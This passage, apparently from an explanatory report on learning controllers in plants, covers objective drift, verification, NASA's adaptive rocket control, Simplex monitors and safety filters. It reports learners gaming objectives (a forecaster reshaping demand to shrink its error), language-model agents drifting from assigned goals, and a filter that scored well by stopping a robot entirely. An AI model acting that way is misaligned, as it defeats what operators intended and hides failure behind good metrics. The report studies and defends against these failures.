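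Two other figures misled him because of how he collected them. During training, the software adds random noise to the robot's commands so that it tries new movements. A measure of foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target, but the noise was tipping the foot onto its toe, and without noise the robot didn't lift the foot at all. In a balance test, he started many simulated robots at the same moment and pushed them all after the same delay, so every push came at the same point in the stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. When he randomised the timing, the figures for walking robots, averaged over four directions, became 3% and 47%. Testing more robots would not have corrected the error, because he would have pushed them all at the same point too.

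A target can also be impossible. Bora's first target movement for a leg lift respected every joint limit, but it put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the foot it was standing on. He tried seven changes to the reward and the training method, and none made the robot stand on one leg. Changing the reward only changed which other movement scored highest. Similarly, if a plant's setpoint is beyond the equipment's capacity, the controller could settle on whichever failure the objective penalises least.

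Bora, the study's only author, trained one controller for one robot, all in simulation. The case for the mechanisms rests on short derivations that anyone can check, so it doesn't depend much on the size of the experiment. But the study can't show how often the mechanisms occur.

### Objectives that the system changes itself

Many plants let software adjust setpoints, usually for good reasons. For example, an optimiser can appropriately raise the chilled-water temperature on a cool day because it evaluates each setpoint against a fixed measure, such as the plant's running cost. If there is no fixed measure for evaluating setpoints, the objective being optimised can drift from the one intended.

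Suppose chilled water should be at 7 degrees, and each week a supervising program moves the setpoint a tenth of the way towards the temperature the plant achieved, to keep the target realistic. During a hot summer, the plant can only cool the water to 9 degrees. After ten weeks the setpoint is 8.3, and the recorded error has fallen from 2 degrees to 0.7, although the water is still at 9 degrees. When the weather cools, the plant reaches 8.3, so the program never lowers the setpoint, and another hot summer can raise it further.

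The objective can also change by accident. Bora's software saved the robot's network at the end of each stage, but not the difficulty level it had reached. The speed target had risen to 1.7 metres per second, but in the next stage it restarted at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds. During those rounds, the robot did not train at the faster speeds it had already learned. Average terrain difficulty also dropped from 5.6 to 3.5 for the same reason. A company updating a plant controller could make this mistake by installing the new network with the factory's default limits instead of the limits the plant's operators had since adjusted. Bora's solution is to save the difficulty level as part of the model.

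A learning system may also leave its objective unchanged but make it easier to satisfy by changing the inputs it will later receive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training rewards a system for doing this. Such changes improve the system's score, so training can select for them, whereas the retraining loops in the previous section changed their data as a side effect.

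Suppose the company compares two versions of the cooling forecaster and keeps the one with the smaller forecasting error. One doesn't affect the building's demand and is wrong by 5 kilowatts on average. The other causes so much pre-cooling that afternoon demand is nearly flat and easy to predict, so it is wrong by only 2 kilowatts. The company keeps the second version and pays for the extra cooling. The company creates this incentive by comparing versions over whole months, which is long enough for a version to benefit from the conditions it has created, even though neither version plans ahead.

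Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which one action gives a larger immediate reward and the other makes later rewards larger. A system that its designers meant to be short-sighted should always take the immediate reward. Some systems failed the test when an outer layer of training selected among learners by their results, as the company did with its forecasters. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also failed in some cases. Swapping learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier actions, fixed the problem. The owner of several similar buildings could do something similar by rotating the forecasters among them. But if a building holds the effects of pre-cooling for days, a forecaster would have to move on before it could benefit from them.

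### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent's objective is usually a piece of text, which the agent reads along with the record of everything that has happened since. As the record grows, the instruction makes up a smaller part of what the agent reads. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue the patterns in the agent's own record instead of following the instruction.

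Those models date from 2024, so the amounts are weak evidence about current agents. For plants, the mechanism matters more than the amounts, because an agent supervising a kiln would produce 100,000 tokens of records fairly quickly and would then have to summarise or discard some of them. Suppose it rewrites its notes once a day, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the instruction to keep the air above a minimum humidity. The instruction then has about a 40% chance of surviving 90 days. Engineers can prevent this loss by keeping the objective in a file that the agent can't edit and showing it to the agent at every decision, but that doesn't prevent the agent from interpreting the objective differently after three months of notes about saving energy.

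### What has happened in physical plants

The X-15's MH-96 is probably the best-documented case of a learning controller in a physical system acting on a misleading measurement. It cut its gain when turbulence or electrical noise inflated its measurement of the aircraft's oscillation. The over-drying in Swedish sawmills, another physical case, shows how far a convenient measurement can be from the wanted result, although no learning controller caused it.

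The rest of the evidence comes from simulations and text. RISE's kiln and Bora's robot were simulated, Krueger and colleagues used toy environments, and the measurements of goal drift come from a simulated trading task. None of these sources documents a working plant in which a learning controller gradually came to pursue the wrong objective.

That absence is weak reassurance, because such a case would hardly show up in the figures companies publish. Yokogawa's customers report using less steam and Google reported using less energy, but both are quantities the controller was trying to reduce. The imaginary chiller controller would have shown a 19% saving too. To find out whether a plant's owners also got what they wanted, someone would have to measure things the controller doesn't optimise, such as repair costs and equipment life, and compare them over several years with those of a similar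 plant under a frozen controller.

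## What can be proved about a controller that keeps changing

Engineers judge a controller safe on the strength of evidence such as proofs, simulations and hours of operation without failure. Sceptics argue that a controller which learns in service can never have such evidence for long:

1. Evidence of safety concerns a particular controller.
2. Each update replaces that controller with a different one.
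3. The evidence therefore lapses with each update.

If a controller runs for n hours without failing, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3/n times an hour. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years. If a new version arrives every month and the count restarts, a month without failures can only show that the version fails less than about once every 240 hours. If the controller updates at every step, there is almost no operating evidence for its current parameters.

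The first premise is incomplete because the evidence concerns a controller together with a plant. At a fixed gain of 1, the chilled-water loop is stable for any command strength b below 2, so a technician who fits a valve 2.5 times as strong makes it unstable without touching the controller. Freezing a controller keeps the evidence valid only while the plant stays the same, and owners want learning mostly because plants change.

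The argument means that anyone who lets a controller learn has to explain what their evidence is about, if not the current parameters. It could be about the update law, a whole set of controllers, each new version in turn, or the size of the change between versions. The argument doesn't show that a frozen controller is safer.

### Proving properties of the update law

The update law stays the same while the parameters change, so a proof about the law can remain valid after any number of updates. The Lyapunov proofs described earlier are of this kind and need no computation while the controller runs, but they assume that the model has the right form and, in their basic version, that there are no disturbances.

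Even where those assumptions hold, the conclusion can be weak. Many of the classical theorems establish only that all signals stay bounded, and as Brian Anderson points out, a bounded signal can still be absurdly large. The motor from the section on drift shows how. Without a disturbance it obeys

dx/dt = −k·x, dk/dt = γ·x²,

where x is the deviation, γ is the adaptation rate, and k is negative for as long as the controller underestimates how unstable the motor is. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that x² + k²/γ never changes. The deviation therefore peaks when k passes through zero, at

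√(x(0)² + k(0)²/γ).

If x starts at 1, k starts at −4 and γ is 0.01, the deviation reaches 40 before it dies away. If γ is 0.0001, it reaches 400. The proof is valid in both cases, but deviations this large would probably make the motor hit something.

Faster learning lowers the peak (to 1.6 with γ = 10) but makes any delay missing from the model more dangerous. The designer can't calculate the peak in advance, because that requires the starting value of k, which depends on the motor property the controller is meant to learn.

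Practical update laws also tend to include parts that no proof covers. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, adjusts its own control gain in flight. One part of the update law raises the gain when the rocket responds sluggishly, another returns it to normal, and a third lowers it when the commands oscillate quickly. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers found a Lyapunov proof for a modified version of the first two parts. They knew of no way to do the same for the third, so they studied it with describing functions, as Jeb Orr did with the X-15's limit cycle.

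### Verifying every controller the law can reach

Engineers can avoid relying on the update law by restricting what it can do. Suppose they don't know whether the readings in the chilled-water loop arrive on time, which allows stable gains up to 2, or one step late, which allows stable gains up to 1. If separate software keeps the gain between 0.3 and 0.9, every gain the controller can choose is stable in both cases. The gain would stay in that range even if the update law were badly designed or contained a bug.

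However, checking every gain in the range isn't enough if the gain keeps moving. Take a loop that behaves like a weight on a spring,

x″ + 0.2·x′ + k·x = 0,

where k is the gain. For any fixed k between 0.5 and 2, the oscillation dies out. But if k is 0.5 whenever x moves away from zero and 2 whenever it moves back, each half-swing is about 45% larger than the last. Engineers must therefore also prove that the gain changes slowly, or apply a stricter test, such as the circle criterion, that covers every variation within the range however fast it is.

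The computation needed grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Checking ten values of one gain takes ten calculations, but checking every combination of ten values for ten parameters takes ten billion, or almost four months of computing at a thousandth of a second each. Methods that bound the behaviour of a whole region at once can avoid much of this work, but they often reject sets that are safe. For a neural network with thousands of changing weights, verifying the whole set looks hopeless unless the weights are limited so tightly that the network can barely learn.

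### NASA's adjustable gain

NASA's controller stays within what engineers can check, because it learns one number for each axis of rotation. The rocket has a conventional controller whose gains engineers worked out before launch, and the adaptive part multiplies that controller's output by kT. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, published the original law in 2012. With the values from their simulations, it is

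dka/dt = 500·(1 − ka/1.5)·e² − 50,000·ka·s − 0.05·(kT − 1), with kT = 0.5 + ka.

Here e measures the gap between the rocket's motion and a reference model's, and s measures the strength of fast oscillations in the command. The last term is leakage that pulls the multiplier towards 1 instead of zero, with a time constant of 20 seconds. When nothing is wrong, the rocket goes back to its conventional controller.

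The limits on kT follow from the equation. At ka = 1.5 the first term is zero and the others can only lower ka, so kT never exceeds 2. At ka = 0 the second term is zero and the last is positive, so kT never falls below 0.5. The proof requires no assumptions about the rocket, the wind or the sensors. The limits also match a requirement from conventional stability analysis, where engineers commonly require that a rocket's gain could double or halve (a margin of 6 decibels) before the loop becomes unstable.

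The limits leave little margin, however. The example rocket in Orr and VanZwieten's paper is on the edge of instability when kT reaches 2. Orr and VanZwieten also allow designers to set the upper limit slightly above the point at which a healthy rocket would become unstable, so that the controller can raise the gain further if a fault has weakened the rocket's response. Not every gain within the limits is then safe, and the designer depends on the oscillation term to lower the gain in time.

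Orr and VanZwieten simulated ten flights with the same adaptive settings. The adaptation made little difference in three near-normal flights and slightly improved performance in three harder ones. In the other four, the conventional controller lost control of the rocket and the adaptive one kept it. In one of these, the researchers tripled the aerodynamic force that turns the rocket off course and added a strong wind shear, and the adaptive controller raised the multiplier to about 1.5. In another, the rocket's body flexed at a frequency 30% lower than expected, and the adaptive controller cut the multiplier to nearly 0.5. A similar modelling error destroyed a Conestoga rocket in 1995.

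NASA then spent two years, from 2014 to 2016, on a separate assessment of stability. Its usual method, simulating thousands of flights under randomly varied conditions, was of limited use because the conventional controller handled those conditions by itself and the adaptive part hardly acted. Engineers added extreme cases chosen to break the controller, checked the loop with the gain at each of its limits, and used the circle criterion to test whether a changing gain could destabilise the rocket. In simulation, the adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, so the loop tolerated a further 1.8-fold error in the gain.

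The controller has flown on two vehicles. In 2013, it flew on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow response along 95 trajectories. In further tests, it suppressed a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. On 16 November 2022, it flew on the uncrewed Artemis I. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the multiplier stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw while the boosters were burning out. They report that it then moved further from 1 but stayed within the range predicted in simulation.

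Artemis I is therefore good evidence that the adaptation does no harm on a normal flight. Nothing went seriously wrong, so the flight didn't test whether the adaptation would save a failing rocket. The evidence that it would comes from simulations and from tests on the fighter.

### Verifying each version before release

A company can also accept the sceptical argument in full and collect new evidence for every version of the controller. This suits controllers released in discrete versions, but it rules out learning at every step unless the check is as quick as the update, as the ν-gap test is for a new gain.

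NASA engineers did something similar. They made the changes to the algorithm recommended in the assessment and repeated the relevant analyses. They also repeated the main analyses between 2017 and 2022 as their models of the rocket improved. The work took about eleven years from first design to first flight, for one multiplier per axis. Later rounds presumably cost less because the tools already existed, but few companies could afford anything similar every month.

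Software can partly automate the verification of a neural network. In a common design, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. The network is linear for any given pattern of active and inactive units, so it is easy to verify for one pattern. But n units can form up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools avoid listing the patterns by calculating bounds on the network's output.

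The bounds get looser in reachability analysis, where the tool has to follow the control loop over time. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the network has learned u = −0.5·x, and x starts somewhere between −1 and 1. A simple tool finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the two ranges, which puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its range extends to about 58 in each direction, although the real deviation is below 0.001. The range grows because the tool doesn't account for u always having the opposite sign to x. Better tools keep track of that relation, but they need more computation, and the amount grows with the size of the network and the length of the prediction.

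This kind of verification is not yet feasible for the largest models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to large foundation models (general-purpose networks such as language models). It is also hard to specify exactly what such a model should do, and a proof needs that specification. They recommend verifying the smaller components and interfaces around the model and not relying on the model itself for safety. Verifying a small network that sets a few valves is much more realistic.

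Verification can also pass a dangerous version if the model of the plant is wrong. A check using the rival water model, which fitted every record made at a gain of 0.7, would have passed a gain of 2.37, which makes the real plant oscillate. Repeating the same check for every release wouldn't reveal the mistake. Only new data from the plant could reveal it, and only if the commands varied enough.

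### Carrying a statistical guarantee across updates

If a new version of a controller differs only slightly from the old one, engineers might keep the old evidence but give it less weight. Conformal prediction, which robots can use to set safety margins from recorded errors, can do this precisely. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to controllers that keep a plant inside a permitted region. Such a controller uses an imperfect model of the plant, so it allows a margin, r, for the model's error. Engineers use recorded runs to choose r so that the error stays within it in, say, 90% of runs.

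But changing r changes the controller, which takes the plant into other states, where the model may be worse. This goes badly in one of the paper's examples, where a quantity x must stay above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the plant is dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u, so commands move x in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. Engineers record two-second runs with a constant command of −0.3, starting from random values of x between 0 and 1. In every run x rises, so the plant stays safe, and in 90% of runs the model error stays below 1.34.

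They then build a controller with a margin of 1.34. To keep x well above zero, it commands u = 1.34 − 0.5·x, which would push x up if the model were right, but the real x falls. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, and every run leaves the permitted region within 1.2 seconds. The calibration was valid only for the old controller. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but a milder form of this problem occurs whenever a model's accuracy depends on where the controller takes the plant.

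The remedy is to widen the margin by a bound on how much the error can grow because of the update. Let r be the current margin, q the threshold that engineers have just measured with it, and r′ the next margin. The requirement is

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|,

where κ is the most that the error can change for each unit of change in the margin. When q is below r and κ is below 1, the smallest margin that satisfies this is (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ). The guarantee then covers the next controller before anyone runs it. Binny and Dixit's method for mobile robots also recalculates the margin repeatedly, but it doesn't widen it in advance.

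Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In one, a robot crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, and disturbances near the obstacles deflect its commands. They ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. They required the error to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with the error inside the margin | Runs without a collision |
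|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round, no widening | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated and widened | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The widening was small. With κ = 0.3 and a margin that fell from about 2.75 to 2.38, the widening was roughly 0.11 at first, or 5% of the margin, and shrank towards zero as the margin settled. In another simulation, which balanced a pendulum, κ was 0.8 and the margin started at 2, far above the measured threshold of about 0.53. The formula gives a margin of 1.18 after the first update, of which 0.65 is widening. The widening can therefore be larger than the measured threshold when the controller changes a lot.

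The maze result is only weak evidence for the widening. The widening adds almost nothing once the margin has settled, so it does not explain the final difference between 87.2% and 99.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from the method's correction for having only 200 calibration runs, which uses the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st. All three methods avoided every collision, while about 74% of runs without a margin ended in one, so having a margin mattered far more in this maze than correcting it for updates.

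The bound κ is the hardest part to justify. The paper's formula for it contains a term that grows exponentially with the length of the run. If small differences between trajectories can grow by a factor of e each second, that term is about 160,000 for the maze's 12-second runs, but the method requires κ to be below 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 in their simulations instead of calculating it. They suggest estimating it from data, which makes the guarantee depend on that estimate. Their proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below 1/3. Only the maze simulation meets this condition, although the margin settled in the others too.

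The guarantee is also modest for a plant. It covers each run separately, so with one run a day at the 90% level, the chance of a month without an excess error could be as low as 4% if the runs are independent. An excess error doesn't have to cause an accident, as the maze showed, but the guarantee no longer applies to that run. Each update needs new calibration runs, and at one a day, 200 of them would take a building more than six months. The method also assumes that starting conditions come from the same distribution and that only the controller has changed, so a worn pump would invalidate the guarantee.

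Only one number, the margin, changes between versions here. Bounding the effect of retraining a whole neural network would be much harder. For now, the method counters the sceptical argument only for small changes to a controller with a known structure. NASA's limits also work for such changes.

### Assurance cases that operating evidence can void

These kinds of evidence all depend on assumptions that can become false while the plant runs. Engineers usually collect evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. If they write it once, before commissioning, nothing alerts them when an assumption fails.

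Zheng and colleagues propose keeping the specifications under version control, so that they change along with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation. Each component would have a contract that lists the conditions it needs, such as sensor quality or a maximum delay, and the properties its outputs should have. When a condition fails, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded. This is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show that such a system works in a plant.

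Engineers could make a simple case of this kind for the chilled-water loop. They would claim that the loop is stable because the gain stays between 0.3 and 0.9 and changes slowly, readings arrive at most one step late, and the command strength b is close to 1. With one step of delay, the gain times b must stay below 1. If a test finds that b has risen to 1.05, the largest possible product is 0.945, so the claim still holds, with a smaller margin. If b has risen to 1.2, the product could reach 1.08, so the claim no longer holds and the engineers would have to lower the upper limit on the gain to below 0.83.

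Statistical claims can weaken gradually. Suppose the case states that the model error stays within its margin in at least 90% of runs. If the error exceeded the margin in eight of the next 50 runs, that would be mildly worrying, since a true rate of 10% produces at least eight such runs about 12% of the time. Twelve would be strong evidence against the claim, because the same rate produces at least twelve only about 0.3% of the time.

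When a plant runs steadily, months without an alarm can make an assurance case look stronger than it is. If the water stays at its setpoint for two months, b could rise to 1.2 without any reading to show it, just as NASA's ordinary simulations barely exercised the adaptive gain. It would be safer to give each claim an expiry date, so that the claim about b lapses unless someone has varied the commands and measured b in, say, the past month. The plant also needs something that can take over when a claim lapses, because the chillers have to keep running while engineers fix the assurance case.

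## Run-time limits on an adapting controller

When a claim in an assurance case lapses, the plant can keep running on a controller that doesn't depend on that claim. For the chilled-water loop, a controller with a fixed gain of 0.4 would work, because it stays stable until the command strength b reaches 2.5, even with readings one step late. Something has to detect the lapse and switch controllers in time, preferably without relying on an operator who may be as busy as Adams was in the X-15.

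### Handing control to a fallback

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor decides at every step which one commands the plant. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a 1994 proposal for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It suits learning controllers because the safety argument depends only on the fallback, the monitor and the plant, so it still holds after any update to the learner.

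The argument works only if the monitor switches while the fallback can still recover the plant. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 10 and is filling by 0.4 a step, and the pump can change that rate by only 0.1 a step. After the fallback takes over, the level rises by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.6 in total, before it stops rising. If the tank is filling by 0.4 a step when the monitor switches, the fallback can't prevent an overflow from any level above 9.4.

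A monitor that switches at 9.4 still switches too late, because the learner acts between checks. At a level of 9, the fallback could stop the rise at 9.6. But if the learner keeps control for one more step and speeds up the pump, the level reaches 9.5 and is rising by 0.5 a step. It then rises another 1.0 before the fallback can stop it, and the tank overflows. The monitor must therefore check the worst state the learner could reach by the next step, which means switching at any level above 8.5.

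Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for a real pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network normally balanced the pole, with a fixed-gain controller as the fallback. The monitor used the angles and speeds of the arm and pole to calculate an index that was below 1 wherever the fallback could certainly recover the pole. When a push made the network start to lose the pole, the monitor switched to the fallback, which recovered it.

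The researchers' monitor checked the present state instead of predicting the next one because time and computing power were limited. They point out that a guarantee would need the prediction, but they accepted the risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The monitor also switched away from the network if commands stopped arriving on time, which matters for large networks whose computing time varies.

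Simplex limits what a learning controller can do, but it doesn't make the controller easier to verify. Zheng and colleagues therefore put a Simplex layer underneath systems that contain large foundation models, to protect against errors that testing and verification missed.

### Filtering each command

A safety filter intervenes more gently, by changing a command only as much as necessary. Take a simpler tank, in which each command u changes the level directly:

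x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The level must stay below 10, so the margin is h = 10 − x. The filter lets the margin shrink by at most 20% a step, so h(t+1) must be at least 0.8·h(t). At x = 9 the margin is 1, and the filter allows a command u of up to 0.2. It passes a learner's command of 0.1 unchanged and reduces a command of 3 to 0.2. At x = 9.2 the largest permitted command is 0.16. Because each step preserves at least 80% of the remaining margin, the level can approach 10 but never reach it.

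A function such as h is called a control barrier function. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule, in which any number ρ from 0 to 1 can replace 0.8. After t steps the margin is at least ρ^t times its starting value, so it can't become negative.

The rule tolerates errors in the modelled actuator strength much better than sensor bias. If the actuator is s times as strong as the model assumes, the margin shrinks by up to 20%·s per step, so the level can't cross 10 unless s exceeds 5. But if the sensor reads 0.5 too low, the filter enforces a limit of 10.5 instead of 10. If the level then starts at 9 and the learner always requests more than the filter allows, the level crosses 10 on the fifth step.

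Unmeasured inflow is also dangerous. If rain adds 0.1 a step, the level settles where the filter drains 0.1 a step, which is at 10.5. The choice of percentage trades these errors against each other and against speed:

| Largest fall in the margin per step | Actuator strength tolerated | Highest level with an unmeasured inflow of 0.1 | Steps to fill from 5 to 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times the model's | 11.0 | 38 |
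| 20% | 5 times | 10.5 | 18 |
| 50% | 2 times | 10.2 | 6 |

The margin must also account for what the actuator can do. In the tank with the slow pump, at a level of 9.4 and a rate of 0.4, the 20% rule would allow a rise of 0.12, but the pump can't reduce the rise below 0.3, so no command satisfies the rule. Subtracting the stopping distance from the margin, as the Simplex monitor does, fixes this.

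Sometimes no safe command exists, however good the margin. In such cases, the neural network filter that Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train in *FAITH* chooses the command with the smallest predicted peak harm. In their simulations of a humanoid robot standing near a person, the robot steadied itself after a light push, but after a strong one it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. Zhang and colleagues stress that their filter relies on a learned estimate of safety and is not a formal certificate.

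### Limiting the learning loop

Filters and fallbacks act on commands. Engineers can also limit how the controller changes, so that it needs fewer interventions.

*Capping the adaptation rate* gives the monitor more time to detect a fault. Suppose the chilled-water readings arrive one step late, which makes any gain above 1 unstable, and a fault in the learning loop keeps raising the gain from 0.5. With a cap of 0.01 a step and one step a minute, the gain takes 50 minutes to reach 1. But it also takes 50 minutes to double when it should, for example after a pump loses half its capacity. A cap alone doesn't stop slow drift, since the gain in the motor example was rising by only 0.0004 a second when the loop failed. The gain also needs a fixed range, and designers can use the ν-gap to find how large a single change the loop tolerates.

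*Freezing* stops the learning when signals carry too little information. Checking that the readings vary isn't enough, as the water loop with its fixed gain of 0.7 showed. If x varies with size 1, the excitation matrix, averaged over the readings, is

[1, −0.7; −0.7, 0.49],

and its eigenvalues are 1.49 and 0. The total looks healthy, but the zero means that learning should stop. Adding a random probe of size 0.1 to the commands raises the smaller eigenvalue to about 0.007. The threshold for freezing should therefore apply to the smallest eigenvalue and should depend on how noisy the readings are.

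*Waiting between updates* lets the effects of one change die out before the next. If deviations in a loop shrink by 10% per step, a disturbance takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its initial size, so an update can't be judged fairly much before then. Waiting also protects stability. If each change of controller could double the deviation, waiting seven steps between changes would bring it back to slightly below its size before the change, but changing every three steps could make it grow without limit.

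*Staged release* hands control to a new version gradually. The new version might first run in shadow mode, calculating commands while the old version controls the plant. This exposes absurd commands, but it doesn't expose a wrong model that fits the old controller's records, because the plant never responds to the new commands. Before full release, the new version therefore has to control real equipment in a limited trial, such as one building out of ten, or the whole plant for an hour while operators watch.

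*Rollback* restores an earlier version of the controller when the new one performs badly, but it can't return the plant to its earlier condition. The old version may work poorly on a pump that has since worn, so engineers should test it again if it has been out of use for long.

### A trial of gates and rollback on a simulated robot

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two of these limits work. A simulated two-armed robot had to fit a peg into a hole. It retrained its skills in 13 rounds, each producing a candidate to replace the current version. In each of four runs, the researchers damaged three candidates by adding random noise to their parameters, giving 12 damaged candidates in total.

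A gate tested each candidate and the current version on 30 fresh attempts, and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. It rejected all 12 damaged candidates. Qin and colleagues say this was almost guaranteed, because they had damaged the candidates with enough noise to lower the reward by well over 10%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, ranging from none in two runs to half in another. Qin and colleagues don't know how many of those would have been improvements, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

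Chance alone can produce many such rejections. If the reward from a single attempt has a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a candidate as good as the current version will score over 10% worse about one time in ten when each is tried 30 times. With 120 attempts each, that falls to about one in 200. A simulator can run those 240 attempts quickly, but a plant that can make only one a day would need eight months.

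In a separate set of runs without the gate, the system restored the previous version whenever reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This rollback caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and was never triggered unnecessarily. All three misses were in the same run, where the drops of 9.5%, 6% and 13.4% were below the threshold. With neither limit, the damaged versions lowered the reward by 14.5% on average, and in 11 of 12 cases about one more round of training repaired the damage.

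Both rules compare a version only with its recent predecessors, so they can miss a gradual decline, a weakness this test could not show. Seven successive losses of 9% would pass the gate and leave the reward at about half its original value. A steady loss of 7% a round would never trigger the rollback. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version would catch this decline.

The results come from one task, one learning method and four runs in simulation. The gate and rollback ran in the experiment's own software, not in the software that would operate the robot. Restoring a version didn't reset each skill's record of its best reward, which could still refer to the discarded version.

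Qin and colleagues report that their own safety filter removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five single-arm tasks, but the robot completed none of the tasks. The filter set the whole command to zero when the robot was inside a forbidden zone, which they had placed across the middle of its workspace. Across six tasks, it did this in 75% to 100% of steps. Their first evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks, so the filter scored almost perfectly by stopping the robot.

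It is less clear how much the filter reduced the robot's success rate, because without it the robot also failed every attempt at the five tasks and succeeded in only 2% of attempts at the sixth. The share of discarded commands is better evidence that the filter was unusable. Running the filter on a movement already known to be safe, and checking whether the filter changed it, would have been a simple way to find the mistake.

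### When the filter's own model or sensor is wrong

The filter depends on a model and sensors that age along with the plant. A Simplex fallback has the same problem. If wear halves the rate at which the slow pump can change speed, a level rising by 0.4 units a step will rise another 1.4 units before it stops, instead of 0.6. The monitor would still switch to the fallback at the old level, and the tank would overflow.

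The evidence supports this objection. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model's prediction error was the main predictor of how well the filter worked. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the model was good, the filter cut the share of steps that broke the safety limit from 23% to zero without reducing the reward.

Another weakness of learned filters is that their accuracy depends on which commands they receive. In *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), all the learned filters performed poorly with one controller on a navigation task that used camera images, but two did well with controllers that imitated recorded behaviour. So an update to the learner could make a learned filter unsafe even if neither the filter nor the plant changed. The tank's filter doesn't have this weakness,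 because its rule covers every possible command.

A backup can share the main system's faults, just as drifting sensors can share a fault, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends that the backup use different algorithms or sensors from the main system. Nesti and colleagues' second system, built for a small rover, only partly meets this recommendation. Its monitor did not use the camera, but the monitor and the neural network both relied on distances from the same lidar, a laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults.

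For the tank, that means a second level sensor, a lower limit to allow for the largest likely error, and a regular test of how quickly the fallback stops the pump. Letting the filter relearn its own model would be riskier, because the filter could drift too and the safety argument would no longer rest on parts that stay the same.

### Learners that depend on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger itself. Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated robot past obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

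| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and a penalty for needing it | 99.0% | 92.7% |

If the filter failed, the policy trained with the filter alone would therefore do worse than one that had never had a filter. Reducing the policy's reward whenever the filter corrects it removes most of its dependence on the filter. Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained this way on a real humanoid without any filter. The robot walked around obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but these were demonstrations, with no failure rate given.

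Zhang and colleagues accept the policy's dependence on the filter and keep the filter on permanently. Their policy trains on the results of the filtered commands, so it learns to perform well despite the corrections. In simulation, a walking humanoid had a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. That is a good trade-off as long as the filter works, but the penalty still seems sensible for a plant as a second layer of protection.

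A controller that estimates a model can also fail if a filter changes its commands and it learns from the results as if its own commands had been applied. Suppose the chilled water is 10 degrees too warm after a shutdown. The plant has a = b = 1 and the learner's estimate of b is correct, so its gain is 1. A filter limits every command to between −2 and 2. The learner commands −10, the filter sends −2, and the water cools by 2 degrees. If the learner divides that change by its own command, it gets b = 0.2 and raises the gain to 5. The next command is −40, the water again cools by 2 degrees, and the estimate falls to 0.05.

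By the time the water reaches its setpoint, after five steps, the gain is 120. A deviation of 0.1 degrees then produces a command of −12. The filter reduces this to −2, but the water still overshoots to 1.9 degrees below the setpoint.

The learner avoids all of this if it records the command the filter sent. It then gets b = 1 at every step, and the gain never changes. The replacement controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated for the X-15 similarly excluded errors caused by saturated actuators. Engineers who retrain a versioned controller need the same information, so the plant's records must contain both the proposed command and the one that reached the actuator.

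### When intervention causes oscillation

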